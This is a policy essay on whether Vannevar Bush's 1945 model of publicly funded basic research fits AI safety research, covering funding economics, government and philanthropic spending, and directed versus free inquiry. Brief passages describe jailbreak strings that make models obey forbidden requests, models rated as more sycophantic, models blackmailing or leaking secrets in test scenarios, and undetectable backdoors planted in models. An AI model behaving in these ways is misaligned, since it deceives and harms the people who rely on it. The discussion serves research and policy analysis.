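# Vannevar Bush's 1945 model of publicly funded basic research, applied to AI safety

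## What Bush proposed in 1945, and what AI safety research is

Vannevar Bush's model of science policy divides the work among government, universities and industry. In *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report to the President of the United States, Bush (1945) proposed that the federal government pay for basic research, which seeks to understand how something works without aiming at a particular product or use. Scientists would choose the questions, their findings would be open to everyone, and industry would turn that knowledge into products. Carnegie Science, the institution Bush headed at the time, calls his model the template for American science policy for the rest of the century. The model still shapes debate about science policy. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios (2026), in *Science*, a report modelled on Bush's, upheld the principle that government must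 support basic research but said that the sequence from laboratory to product no longer describes how discovery happens.

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Bush wrote about penicillin, radar and rayon, but much of his reasoning can also be used to argue for more government funding of such research. It is less clear whether the rest of his arrangement fits. The companies that train the most capable AI models do much of the safety research themselves, hold the models that outsiders would like to study, and decide whether to use what outsiders find. Most of the benefits of safety also go to people outside the company that bears the cost.

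### Bush, Roosevelt's letter and the report

Bush was an engineer and a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before the war. The National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) says he was frustrated there by how hard it was to apply new knowledge to national needs, including military ones. In 1939 he became president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington. He then persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to mobilise the country's scientists, and Roosevelt put him in charge of the effort. As head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, Bush coordinated work on radar, penicillin and the early stages of the atomic bomb.

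On 17 November 1944 Roosevelt wrote to Bush with four questions about the coming peace. He asked how the government could publish what scientists had learned in the war, so far as military security allowed; how it could continue the wartime work in medicine; what it could do to aid research by public and private organisations; and how it could find and train young scientists. To the third question he added that the proper roles of public and private research, and the relation between them, needed careful thought, a comment Backhouse and Maas attribute to Roosevelt himself. *The National Science Foundation* (Mazuzan 1994), a short history by the foundation's own historian, recounts that Bush manoeuvred to have Roosevelt ask for the report, partly to counter a rival plan in the Senate.

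Bush gave each question to a committee. The one on public and private research included the heads of Bell Telephone Laboratories, Polaroid and Standard Oil of Indiana, along with university presidents and professors. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Bush delivered the report to his successor, Harry Truman, on 5 July. The White House released it two weeks later.

### The argument in four links

The main text is short, and its argument comes apart fairly cleanly into four claims, each of which depends on the one before.

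Bush wanted the government to pay for basic research because it is "essentially noncommercial in nature" and industry, left to itself, would neglect it. Endowment income and private gifts for medical research were shrinking, and Europe, ravaged by war, could no longer supply the discoveries that American manufacturers had long relied on. By his figures, industry's research spending rose from $116 million to $240 million a year between 1930 and 1940, and the government's from $24 million to $69 million, nearly all of it on applied work. Spending in colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. He admitted that the definitions behind these numbers were arbitrary and asked readers to trust only the trends. He also recognized that federal money might displace some private giving, but thought the risk worth taking.

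*Scientists choose.* Bush wanted researchers to choose their own questions because nobody can predict which basic projects will prove useful. He thought it statistically certain that some of a large number of projects would yield something important and useful, but many major discoveries had come from experiments with quite different aims. A funder who picks projects for their likely usefulness is therefore guessing, and will tend to exclude the remote and unexpected sources from which progress, especially in medicine, had often come. Progress on a broad front, he wrote, comes from "free intellects, working on subjects of their own choice". Universities suited such work better than industrial laboratories, which had set goals and commercial deadlines. Publicly funded research in which the scientists, rather than the funder, choose the questions and methods can be called unfettered research.

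*Results enter a shared stock of knowledge.* Bush called this stock "scientific capital", a fund from which all practical applications must draw. Much wartime science was still secret, so he proposed a board, half scientists and half military men, to decide what to release. He wanted most of it released. He argued that foreign scientists would in time rediscover whatever the United States kept hidden, and that publishing widely, so that others could build on the results, would make the country safer than restricting them. His proposed agency would also have had a division to encourage publication and exchange scientific information with other countries.

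*Industry applies the results.* Bush supports this part of his argument least. While explaining why companies could not be expected to fund basic research, he added in passing that they would fully rise to the challenge of applying it: "The commercial incentive can be relied upon for that." Elsewhere he pointed out that radio, air conditioning, synthetic fibres and plastics employed millions of people in 1939, though none of these industries had existed at the end of the First World War. These industries all sold things that customers wanted, so they are good evidence that firms will apply knowledge when they can profit from it, but they don't show whether firms will apply knowledge that would mainly protect somebody else.

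Bush hedged the claim a little. He wanted clearer tax rules, so that firms could count on deducting their research costs, and a patent system that small companies could afford to use. One function of his proposed agency was to find better ways of moving research into practical use in industry. Later writers called the sequence from basic research through applied research to development and products the linear model, and historians have argued over whether Bush's report affirmed it.

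### Where Bush did not leave it to the market

Short accounts of the report tend to cover only those four claims, or fewer. Carnegie Science, for instance, summarizes the model as public funding, independent execution and merit-based review. But in several passages, Bush has government do much more than pay professors to follow their curiosity, and these passages may matter more for AI safety than the famous ones.

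Bush held that only the government could undertake military research, because it must be done in secret, it is expensive, and "much of it has no commercial value". The armed services would go on improving existing weapons. A civilian body would take on the long-range work, with money directly from Congress and the power to start its own projects. The military case also differs from the rest of the report, though Bush had no need to spell this out, because the government would both pay for the research and use the results through the Army and Navy. The Navy could adopt a new countermeasure to radar without waiting for a company to see a profit in it.

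He then listed other fields in which the public interest is acute but which private money alone would probably support inadequately: agriculture, housing, public health, certain medical research, and research that needs facilities too expensive for private institutions. He wanted active government support for these fields and complained that, outside the war effort, such support had been "meager and intermittent". His budget estimate for research support covers both basic research in universities and "important applied research in the public interest", so he meant public money to fund some applied research too.

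Penicillin is the most instructive of Bush's examples because it concerns the period between a discovery and its use. Bush wrote that the drug reached the troops in time because the government coordinated and supported the whole programme. Work moved from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed. Medical schools, university science departments, government and pharmaceutical companies all took part, and the government did not dictate how any of them did its share. Bush concluded that public initiative and coordination can be very effective in the development phase of new treatments, which is quite different from trusting commercial incentives to develop them.

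In his passage on industrial research, Bush also admitted that basic research helps some industries more than others, and sooner, and that certain small firms get nothing from it. He thought the obstacle was access, and he recommended further study of a suggestion that "research clinics" might help small businesses use science. He did not consider a firm that understands a finding but has little reason to adopt it.

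### The Five Fundamentals, the budget and the quarrel with Kilgore

To run all this Bush proposed a single agency, a National Research Foundation, and he laid down five principles for it, the Five Fundamentals:

1. Funds must be stable over a period of years, so that researchers can undertake long programmes.
2. The people who run the agency should be citizens chosen only for their interest in its work and their ability to promote it.
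3. The agency should pay outside organisations through contracts or grants, and should operate no laboratories of its own.
4. Universities and research institutes must keep control of their own policy, staff, and the method and scope of their research. Bush called this "of the utmost importance".
5. The agency must answer to the President and Congress.

The third principle would rule out government institutes that do safety research themselves, which some countries have since created. The fourth and fifth are in tension, since an agency that answers to elected politicians has to account for work it has promised not to control. Bush's solution was to let the agency, subject to the usual audits, decide which institutions to fund, and to let those institutions decide the nature and method of their research.

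Bush's proposed budget was modest. He estimated that research support would cost about $10 million a year at first and might rise to about $50 million after perhaps five years. Mazuzan reports that the whole foundation, including its other divisions and scholarships, would need $33.5 million in the first year and $122.5 million by the fifth.

The rival plan came from Harley Kilgore, a New Deal senator from West Virginia who had been introducing science bills since 1942. He wanted an agency under political control that funded applied as well as basic research and spread its money across the country. Kevles (1995), in *Changed Partnership*, adds that he urged support for the social sciences, which many people then regarded as tools for sharing the benefits of technology more fairly. The two men also disagreed about patents. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Whose Drugs Are These?*,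 Kilgore complained that the government was giving away ideas it had paid for, while Bush feared that public control of patents would weaken the incentive to commercialise them. Bush's report would normally have left the government with only a royalty-free licence for its own purposes. The Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946), which represented Kilgore's side, recommended a bill that made the results of federally financed research freely available to the public, reserved at least a quarter of the funds for distribution among the states, and had the President appoint the head of the agency. Congress instead passed a bill closer to Bush's wishes in 1947, and Truman vetoed it. In his veto message (Truman Library, 1947), he objected that part-time members who were "essentially private citizens" would control large public funds, and that most of them would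 work for institutions eligible for the grants. The law that finally created the National Science Foundation (NSF), which Truman signed on 10 May 1950, was a compromise. According to AEI's *To Reshape Federal Science Funding, Lawmakers Should Look to the Past*, the NSF would fund basic research in universities, as Bush had proposed, under a director appointed by the President, as Kilgore had proposed. In his signing statement (Truman Library, 1950), Truman credited Bush's report with recommending such an agency. The NSF's first real budget was $3.5 million. By then the military, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health had taken over much of the work that Bush had meant for one foundation.

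### What AI safety research is, and who does it

The field has no charter comparable to Bush's, and its borders are untidy. Five kinds of work make up most of it.

Alignment research tries to make a model pursue what the people responsible for it intend. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and mark the better one. Researchers then train a second model to predict those judgements and adjust the original model so that its answers score well. A model trained this way can learn to give wrong answers that people rate highly, and a good deal of later alignment research starts from this problem.

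Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between the question and the answer. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that mean little to a human reader. In one technique, researchers train a small additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite those numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Some features correspond to recognisable things, such as a city or a mistake in computer code. Researchers can then strengthen or suppress a feature and watch how the model's answers change, which tests whether the feature affects the answers in the way they suspect.

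Robustness research studies whether a model keeps behaving well when its inputs are strange or hostile. Researchers have written programs that search for strings of apparently meaningless characters that lead a model to comply with a forbidden request when a user adds them to it. They can then train the model to resist those strings. Evaluation measures what a model can do, and what it tends to do, before anyone relies on it. For example, testers might give a new model hacking exercises of rising difficulty and record the hardest one it completes unaided. A typical safeguard against misuse is a second, smaller model that reads each request and draft answer and blocks any that would help somebody make a biological weapon.

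Four kinds of organisation do this work. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models and decide how to release them, include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They have large safety teams and can study their own newest systems from the inside. University researchers often cannot, and many of them use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Nonprofits such as METR, which specialises in evaluating what models can do, have only as much access to unreleased models as the developers agree to give them. The fourth kind is the government institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI tests models itself and funds research by others.

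### Which of Bush's categories it resembles

Safety research as a whole aims at a practical use from the start, so it is not basic research in Bush's sense. Interpretability comes closest, and some of it would fit in a university department with no interest in safety. A misuse filter is plainly development. Most of the field lies between these two. Bush observed that much of the science done in government agencies, such as the Geological Survey and the Department of Agriculture, was "intermediate in character" between basic and applied research, because it ultimately had practical objectives but commonly needed long investigation of a fundamental kind. Alignment research fits this description rather well.

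AI safety research partly resembles military research. Some findings, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, are dangerous to publish. Experiments on large models are expensive, and parts of the work have little commercial value. All three of Bush's reasons for government funding therefore apply to some degree, but much more to some kinds of safety research than to others. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions better is worth money to the company that sells the model. The two fields differ in who uses the results. A government that pays for a better torpedo can order its own navy to use it, whereas the results of safety research have to go into models that private companies build and sell.

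AI safety is a closer match for the neglected public-interest fields on Bush's list, especially public health. His test was whether a field would be cultivated inadequately without more support than private sources would give. Developers already spend their own money on safety, but whether that is adequate depends on how much they spend, on which kinds of work, and what they leave undone. Kratsios quotes Bush's sentence stating this test with approval, and his guidance to federal agencies applies a similar one to AI in scientific research. Given the scale of private investment, it says agencies should give priority to work that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own. Under such a test, safety research that already makes a product more attractive would probably receive little public support.

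The penicillin programme is the most appealing precedent because the government helped bring a research result into use without running the laboratories or the factories. But the companies that learned to make penicillin had a product that doctors and an army at war urgently wanted, an advantage that safety research often lacks. A developer that adds a filter against biological weapons usually has nothing extra to sell, and the people it protects may never be the developer's customers.

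## Who pays: the case for public money, and what is spent now

Bush claimed that industry would neglect basic research, but he did not explain why a profitable company would pass up research that repays its cost. The economists Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow later supplied an explanation, Nelson in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) and Arrow in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Their explanation became the standard economic case for public research funding. It fits some kinds of AI safety research much better than others, because developers have good commercial reasons to fund some of that research themselves.

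### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

Nelson began with how a company decides whether to pay for research. It does so when it expects to gain more than it spends, counting only the gains it can keep. But basic research often produces results that are useful to a different industry, or that rivals can copy as soon as they read about them. Economists call the extent to which the payer can keep the gains "appropriability", and it tends to be low for basic research.

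Suppose an interpretability project costs $10 million and its result would be worth $6 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $30 million, so the project is worth doing, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $4 million. Each does better by waiting for another to pay. In general, if a project costs C and brings a total benefit B, and a company that pays for it keeps a share s of that benefit, the company will fund it when sB is greater than C. Society gains whenever B is greater than C, so companies leave worthwhile projects unfunded when C lies between sB and B.

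Nelson also explained why some companies do basic research anyway. A firm with many products can expect to find a use somewhere for an unforeseen result, which a firm with one product probably can't. A larger firm also has more reason to fund research. If one of the five developers had half the market and stood to gain $15 million, it would pay for the whole project and the others would benefit for free.

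Arrow added two difficulties that remain even when copying is under control. One is uncertainty about whether a line of research will succeed. A company can't easily insure itself against failure, because full coverage would weaken the researchers' incentive to succeed. Cautious companies therefore avoid risky projects that society ought to want, since society can spread the risk over thousands of projects.

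The other difficulty is that an idea costs almost nothing to reuse. If one developer finds a better way to detect deception in a model, a second can apply it without using it up. The most efficient price for the idea is therefore close to zero, but at that price nobody recovers the cost of finding it. A company can recover that cost by charging for the idea or keeping it secret, but then the knowledge is underused. Information is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it. Arrow concluded that private funding would fall short, especially for the most basic research, and that government or some other body that does not depend on profit should finance research.

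Harold Demsetz replied in *Information and Efficiency* (1969) that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal government. Officials can also waste money, favour the well connected or fund what companies would have done anyway. This reply does not refute Arrow's claim that private research falls short, but it means that the shortfall alone does not justify public spending. There must also be some reason to think that the public funder will support the research that companies underfund.

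### Which safety research developers have reason to fund

Nelson's reasoning helps explain why developers fund so much safety research. A handful of companies dominate the market, and each builds most of its products on a few general-purpose models, so a finding about how such models work may be useful across everything the company sells. Safety work also improves the product and protects the company's reputation, since a model that insults customers or helps a teenager make a weapon would cause a scandal and perhaps a lawsuit.

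Developers may even want rivals to copy some of their safety work, since an accident at one company could bring regulation or public hostility on all of them. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. The topics included safeguards that survive attempts to train them away, filters for hazardous training data, and estimates of the worst a model could do after release. The company faced these problems itself, because it had just released open-weight models, which it can't monitor or recall once people have downloaded them. Credits also cost the company less than cash and bring researchers onto its product.

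Developers have weaker commercial motives to study failures that may appear only in models several years away, to support independent checks on their own claims, and to protect people who are not customers of any developer. They do some of this work, but the Nelson and Arrow argument implies that they will do too little.

### Safetywashing: how much safety work is product work?

The most systematic attempt to separate safety from ordinary product improvement, *Safetywashing* (2024), is now more than two years old. In it, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether models score better on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) simply because they are more capable. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting an advance in general capability as an advance in safety.

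The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. This combination gave each model a single capability score and accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, zero means no relation, and minus 100% means the reverse order. They counted anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

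Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. People often used MT-Bench, which measures how well answers match human preferences, as a test of alignment. Its scores had a 78.7% correlation with capability. The correlation was 81.2% for a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, 82.2% for a test of moral knowledge, and 77.7% and 88.8% for two question sets that researchers used to study how to supervise very capable systems. A developer could raise all these scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research.

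On other benchmarks, more capable models tended to do worse. Three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, had correlations with capability between minus 28% and minus 43%. More capable models also tended to be more sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear (minus 66.8%), and to have more hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking (below minus 80%).

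Ren and colleagues argued that safety researchers should leave alone the problems that larger models will solve and work on those that will persist. The same advice suits a public funder, since developers will pay to make their models more capable in any case. But how closely progress on a safety problem correlates with capability doesn't show how much developers spend on it. Developers do work on jailbreaks, which greater capability does not fix, because a successful jailbreak is embarrassing. They have less commercial reason to fix sycophancy, since users may well prefer flattering answers.

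They also named three ways that work gets mislabelled as "safety". People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. Companies report favourable scores to help their image. Researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants, and a government that announces a large safety fund should expect many applications that do this.

The study recommended reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. Later work suggests this figure would be useful but easy to misread. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads the record of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Models' scores on safe and unsafe records combined had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general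 knowledge. For the number of harmless records a model correctly cleared, the correlation was 0.85 across the first nine models but fell to 0.16 as the researchers added more.

R-Judge's official score was also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. Yet Wang and colleagues also found some support for the older finding that certain problems grow with capability. Models with more knowledge tended to do worse in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak secrets.

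Safety benchmarks have other measurement problems too. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) catalogues 195 of them and argues that researchers often use the same name for scores they calculate differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the validity of benchmarks is hard to judge, and that many benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once most models score near the top. A funder can therefore use a benchmark's correlation with capability to question an application, but not to accept or reject it automatically.

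### What developers, philanthropies and governments spend

Spending on AI safety has grown a great deal from a small base. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Several funders now each spend more than the top of that range.

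Developers probably spend the most, but nobody can state the sum with confidence. Accounting rules do not require companies to separate safety research from their other research, and the line would be hard to draw. Training on human feedback, for example, uses the same engineers and computers to make a model both safer and more pleasant to use. Voluntary commitments are also an unreliable guide to spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of systems more intelligent than people, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

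Philanthropic figures are better, though still rough. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the forum LessWrong that relies partly on its author's estimates, describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as by far the largest funder in the field and forecasts that its giving will more than double in 2026. Much of the philanthropic money goes to training, policy work and community events, so total giving is larger than the amount spent on research. The figures also overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the sources of that research nonprofit's 2025 commitments, so adding its income to its donors' giving would count the same dollars twice.

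Britain has the clearest government figures. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025/26 and then £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to keep its existing work going. On 24 October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). If AISI spent the extra money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million.

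The headline figure for that Budget was much larger, at more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together (Koopman 2026, *Budget 2026*). The package includes investment in British AI companies, chip design, tools for finding weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and £165 million for biosecurity. Most of this is not research on making AI models safe, though the biosecurity money may limit the damage if somebody misuses one.

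Even the AI Security Institute's (AISI) budget covers more than research. The institute tests models before release, advises policymakers, does research in-house and has put over £15 million into grants, including grants to outside researchers through its Alignment Project.

| Payer | Amount | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, planned before October 2026 | £60 million a year, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | All of AISI's work, including testing and advice | DSIT |
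| UK government, October 2026 | £120 million extra | AISI's testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million in the first half of 2026 | Money it gave or directed to reducing AI risk | *ai safety funder bulletin* |
| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million in 2026 | All its giving, which also covers animal welfare and democracy | *ai safety funder bulletin* |
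| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned for 2026 | All its causes, including life sciences | *ai safety funder bulletin* |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | Credits to use their models at a new UK biosecurity laboratory | HM Treasury |

These rows should not be added together, because they cover different periods and purposes, and two of the largest are mostly not safety research.

### The American position

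The United States has endorsed safety research more clearly than it has paid for it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, has a section on investing in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness". It says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that their unpredictability makes them hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. This reasoning is close to Bush's on military research, since the government itself wants to use the results. The plan recommends a technology programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, with help from the NSF and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, and priority for these subjects in the next national plan for AI research, but it sets no budget for any of this work.

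The NSF is under strain. Congress gave it about $9 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. For 2026 the White House asked for $3.9 billion, but Congress voted about $8.75 billion. Money that Congress appropriates does not always reach laboratories. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a House hearing in July 2026 at which members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. Kratsios said that he did not know the details, and that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. He also promised $5 billion for AI in science, drawn from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies. That money is for using AI as a scientific tool, not for studying whether AI is safe.

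Kratsios and the budget director, Russell Vought, make the economists' argument in the priorities memo they signed for the 2028 fiscal year, which Kratsios printed as an annex to his report. They tell agencies that government has an advantage over industry where "payoffs are long-horizon, broadly distributed, and difficult to realize privately". Agencies that want to expand later-stage development must explain why it would not happen without federal money. For AI in science, the memo instructs agencies to favour work that industry would neglect, such as shared research outputs and platform technologies.

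The memo does not mention AI safety. Its list of priorities in mathematics and computer science includes the theory of algorithms, the measurement of uncertainty and the mathematics of control, so a safety researcher could probably write an eligible proposal. But the memo gives an agency no particular reason to choose that proposal over another.

Kratsios and Vought also want federal grants to attract contributions from industry, philanthropy, states or foreign partners, which they describe as a sign that the market values the work. For safety research, this is in tension with the instruction to fund what industry neglects, because the less commercial value a project has, the harder it will be to find a company willing to share the cost. Philanthropies could share it instead. Open Philanthropy has already provided part of the money for the NSF's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems,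 which announced its first $10.9 million of awards in 2023.

### Does public money displace private money, or speed up AI?

Bush thought public funding was worth the risk of displacing private donors. In AI, public money could displace spending by some of the richest companies in the world, and it is reasonable to ask why taxpayers should pay for research that those companies need and can afford. For example, if AISI finds the flaws in a new model before release, the developer might employ fewer testers.

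Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether public research money displaces private spending. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000), Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of studies and found that about a third reported that it does. DSIT estimates that each pound of public research money in Britain draws in two pounds of private research spending. That estimate is an average over every subject from medicine to space, so it is weak evidence about a field in which private companies already spend heavily.

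A shortage of researchers may be a bigger problem than a lack of money. Austan Goolsbee argued in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that because the supply of scientists grows slowly, much of any increase in federal research spending goes to higher salaries. Private laboratories must then pay more for the same people, and they do less research. AI safety looks like a clear case, since few people can do the most technical work and developers compete hard to hire them. Funding doctoral students, training and computing avoids some of this because it enlarges the field instead of raising salaries for the people already in it.

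The choice of project matters more than the total amount of public money spent. Funding work that a developer would have paid for anyway saves the developer an expense but adds little research. Public money displaces little private spending when it funds work that no developer has a reason to pay for. Independent testing falls between these cases. A government tester may duplicate some of a company's own work, but the company can't supply the independence, however much it spends.

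Another objection is that safety research can make AI more capable and so bring dangerous systems sooner. The history of alignment research partly supports this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which began largely as safety research, helped turn raw language models into products that people wanted to buy. Interpretability research could have a similar effect if understanding models better helps developers train them more cheaply. Because publicly funded results are usually open, they would help every developer at once, including the least careful.

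Part of the reply is that public grants for safety research are comparatively small. Kratsios puts American companies' spending on research of all kinds at around $700 billion a year, and AISI's whole budget is tiny beside what developers spend on making their models more capable. A grant is unlikely to change the pace of AI progress much unless it happens to produce a method as useful as training on human feedback was. Nobody can rule that out in advance, but a funder can make it less likely by preferring work that mainly protects against harm, such as safeguards that resist tampering or tests for hazardous abilities, over work that promises a generally better model.

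Both objections therefore apply much more strongly to a broad subsidy for anything labelled safety research than to funding for work that developers neglect. But to target neglected work, a government has to decide which questions developers are neglecting, and Bush wanted to let scientists choose the questions.

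## Who chooses the questions: free inquiry or directed programmes

Bush argued that scientists should choose their own questions because nobody can predict which projects will prove useful, but some of a large number will. If each project has a 2% chance of finding something important, the chance of at least one success is about 20% with 11 projects and about 70% with 60. This assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently, so free choice helps only if scientists use it to try different things. If all 60 projects rely on the same assumption about how future AI systems will work, and it is wrong, they will all fail.

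Two American studies in the 1960s tested Bush's claim by tracing finished technologies back to the research behind them, and they reached opposite conclusions. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined 20 weapon systems and identified about 700 advances that had made them possible, of which only 0.3% came from research with no practical aim. The NSF-funded *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968) followed five innovations, including the contraceptive pill and the videotape recorder, and found that about 70% of the key advances came from research with no particular use in view.

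Each sponsor got the answer that suited it, but the studies also covered different periods. Hindsight looked back about twenty years, while the NSF study looked back much further and found that undirected research had peaked between twenty and thirty years before the innovation. Such research may therefore be very valuable and still come too late for a problem only a few years away.

### Stokes and Pasteur's quadrant

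Bush and his advisers thought practical aims tend to crowd out the search for understanding. His committee on public and private research warned that applied research "invariably drives out pure" unless policy prevents it. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes rejected this opposition between basic and applied research. He argued that whether research seeks fundamental understanding is a separate question from whether the researcher has a use in mind. Each answer can be yes or no, so Stokes drew a square with four boxes, one for each combination.

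Niels Bohr modelled the atom to understand it, with no use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted an electric light he could sell, and had little interest in the scientific questions his work raised. Louis Pasteur sought both understanding and practical use. When a manufacturer in Lille asked him why some vats of beet juice weren't fermenting properly, his investigation helped establish that living microorganisms cause fermentation. The remaining box holds work that seeks neither general understanding nor a use, such as the careful observation behind a bird-watcher's field guide.

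Safety research has examples in every box. A filter against requests for biological weapons belongs in Edison's box, and a theorem about what any learning algorithm can learn belongs in Bohr's. A catalogue of odd model behaviour resembles the field guide. Interpretability and much alignment research belong in Pasteur's box, because researchers don't yet understand how models work and want to find out so they can make them safer.

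Stokes weakened Bush's reason for not letting funders choose the questions by pointing out that Pasteur's work on a practical problem led to a deep discovery. He wanted scientists to judge which research was promising and government to judge which needs mattered. But his classification does not settle who should choose a project. A mathematician may take a safety grant to prove a theorem she already wanted to prove, so only the funder has a use in mind.

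### Sarewitz and the replies to him

In *Saving Science*, a 2016 essay in The New Atlantis, the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz called Bush's account of free intellects pursuing their own questions a "beautiful lie". He argued that computers, jet aircraft, satellites and the internet came from decades in which the Defense Department needed particular things, paid for the science and engineering behind them, and found out whether they worked.

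Sarewitz also argued that scientists who answer only to one another can compete for publications and citations for years while producing results that nobody can repeat or use. People who have to build a working device discover that their science is wrong when the device fails, but these scientists have no such check. He took much of his evidence from biomedicine, where many published findings had failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments. He preferred arrangements like the Defense Department's breast cancer programme, which patient campaigners persuaded Congress to fund and in which they help choose the research.

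M. Anthony Mills and Mark Mills replied in *The Science Before the War* (2020) that the technology of the Second World War grew out of earlier research driven by curiosity. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, for example, discovered nuclear fission in 1938 without a bomb in mind, and the Manhattan Project could not have started without that discovery. Sarewitz can accept this and still say that the military turned the discovery into something that worked, so the dispute is partly about which stage deserves the credit.

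Data on grants are harder to reconcile with Sarewitz's view. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat linked 27 years of grants from the National Institutes of Health to later patents. About 30% of the grants led to articles that patents later cited, and basic grants were no less likely to do so than applied ones. Patents are only a rough sign of usefulness, but if undirected work were as unproductive as Sarewitz suggests, basic grants should have done worse.

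*Incentives and Creativity* (2011), an earlier study by Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, found a benefit from freedom itself. It compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs people for several years and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants for specified projects. The Hughes scientists produced far more heavily cited papers and also more that hardly anyone cited, roughly as Bush would have predicted. However, the institute picks exceptional people, and the comparison can't fully adjust for that.

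Sarewitz's test of research, whether the resulting technology works, is easier to apply to some safety research than to the rest. Attackers try to get past a misuse filter on the day of its release, so its makers soon learn about its faults. A method for controlling AI systems more capable than any that exist cannot yet be tested this way, and people might first learn about its faults from an accident. Sarewitz's best argument for directing research is therefore weakest for the work that seems to need direction most urgently.

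### Freedom and direction in safety research

The best reason to let AI safety researchers choose their own questions is that the field has no settled method. Nobody knows whether any current technique for aligning models will work on much more capable ones, so a funder who specifies the technique is guessing.

Some ideas in AI safety have also come from distant fields. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. They drew on work in the theory of computation showing that a weak checker can sometimes verify a far stronger machine's claims by questioning it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues used digital signatures, a tool from cryptography, to show that whoever trains a model could hide a trigger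 that changes its answers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test of the model's answers would reveal the trigger. This matters to any regulator who hopes to certify models by testing them, yet a funder listing safety topics ten years earlier would hardly have included digital signatures.

Urgency is one argument for directed programmes, because research that takes twenty or thirty years to become useful will not help if dangerous systems arrive within five. Another is that university researchers left to themselves may crowd into jailbreaks, for which open-weight models and ready-made benchmarks exist, and neglect dull but necessary work such as repeating a company's safety tests. Even when free to choose their questions, they have to publish, work with the models they can get, and find jobs for their students, often at AI developers, which gives those companies some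 influence over what they study.

A funder can offer money for neglected problems, but Kyle Myers found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) that it took a substantial sum to move medical researchers even a small distance from their usual topics. He studied how they responded when the National Institutes of Health invited proposals on particular subjects. The invitations did attract more productive scientists, which may have made up for the extra cost. A safety funder who wants cryptographers or economists to change subject should therefore expect to pay well.

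A funder can also set the problem and leave the method open. Three public programmes have divided the choice between funder and scientist in different ways.

### Peer review: the NSF

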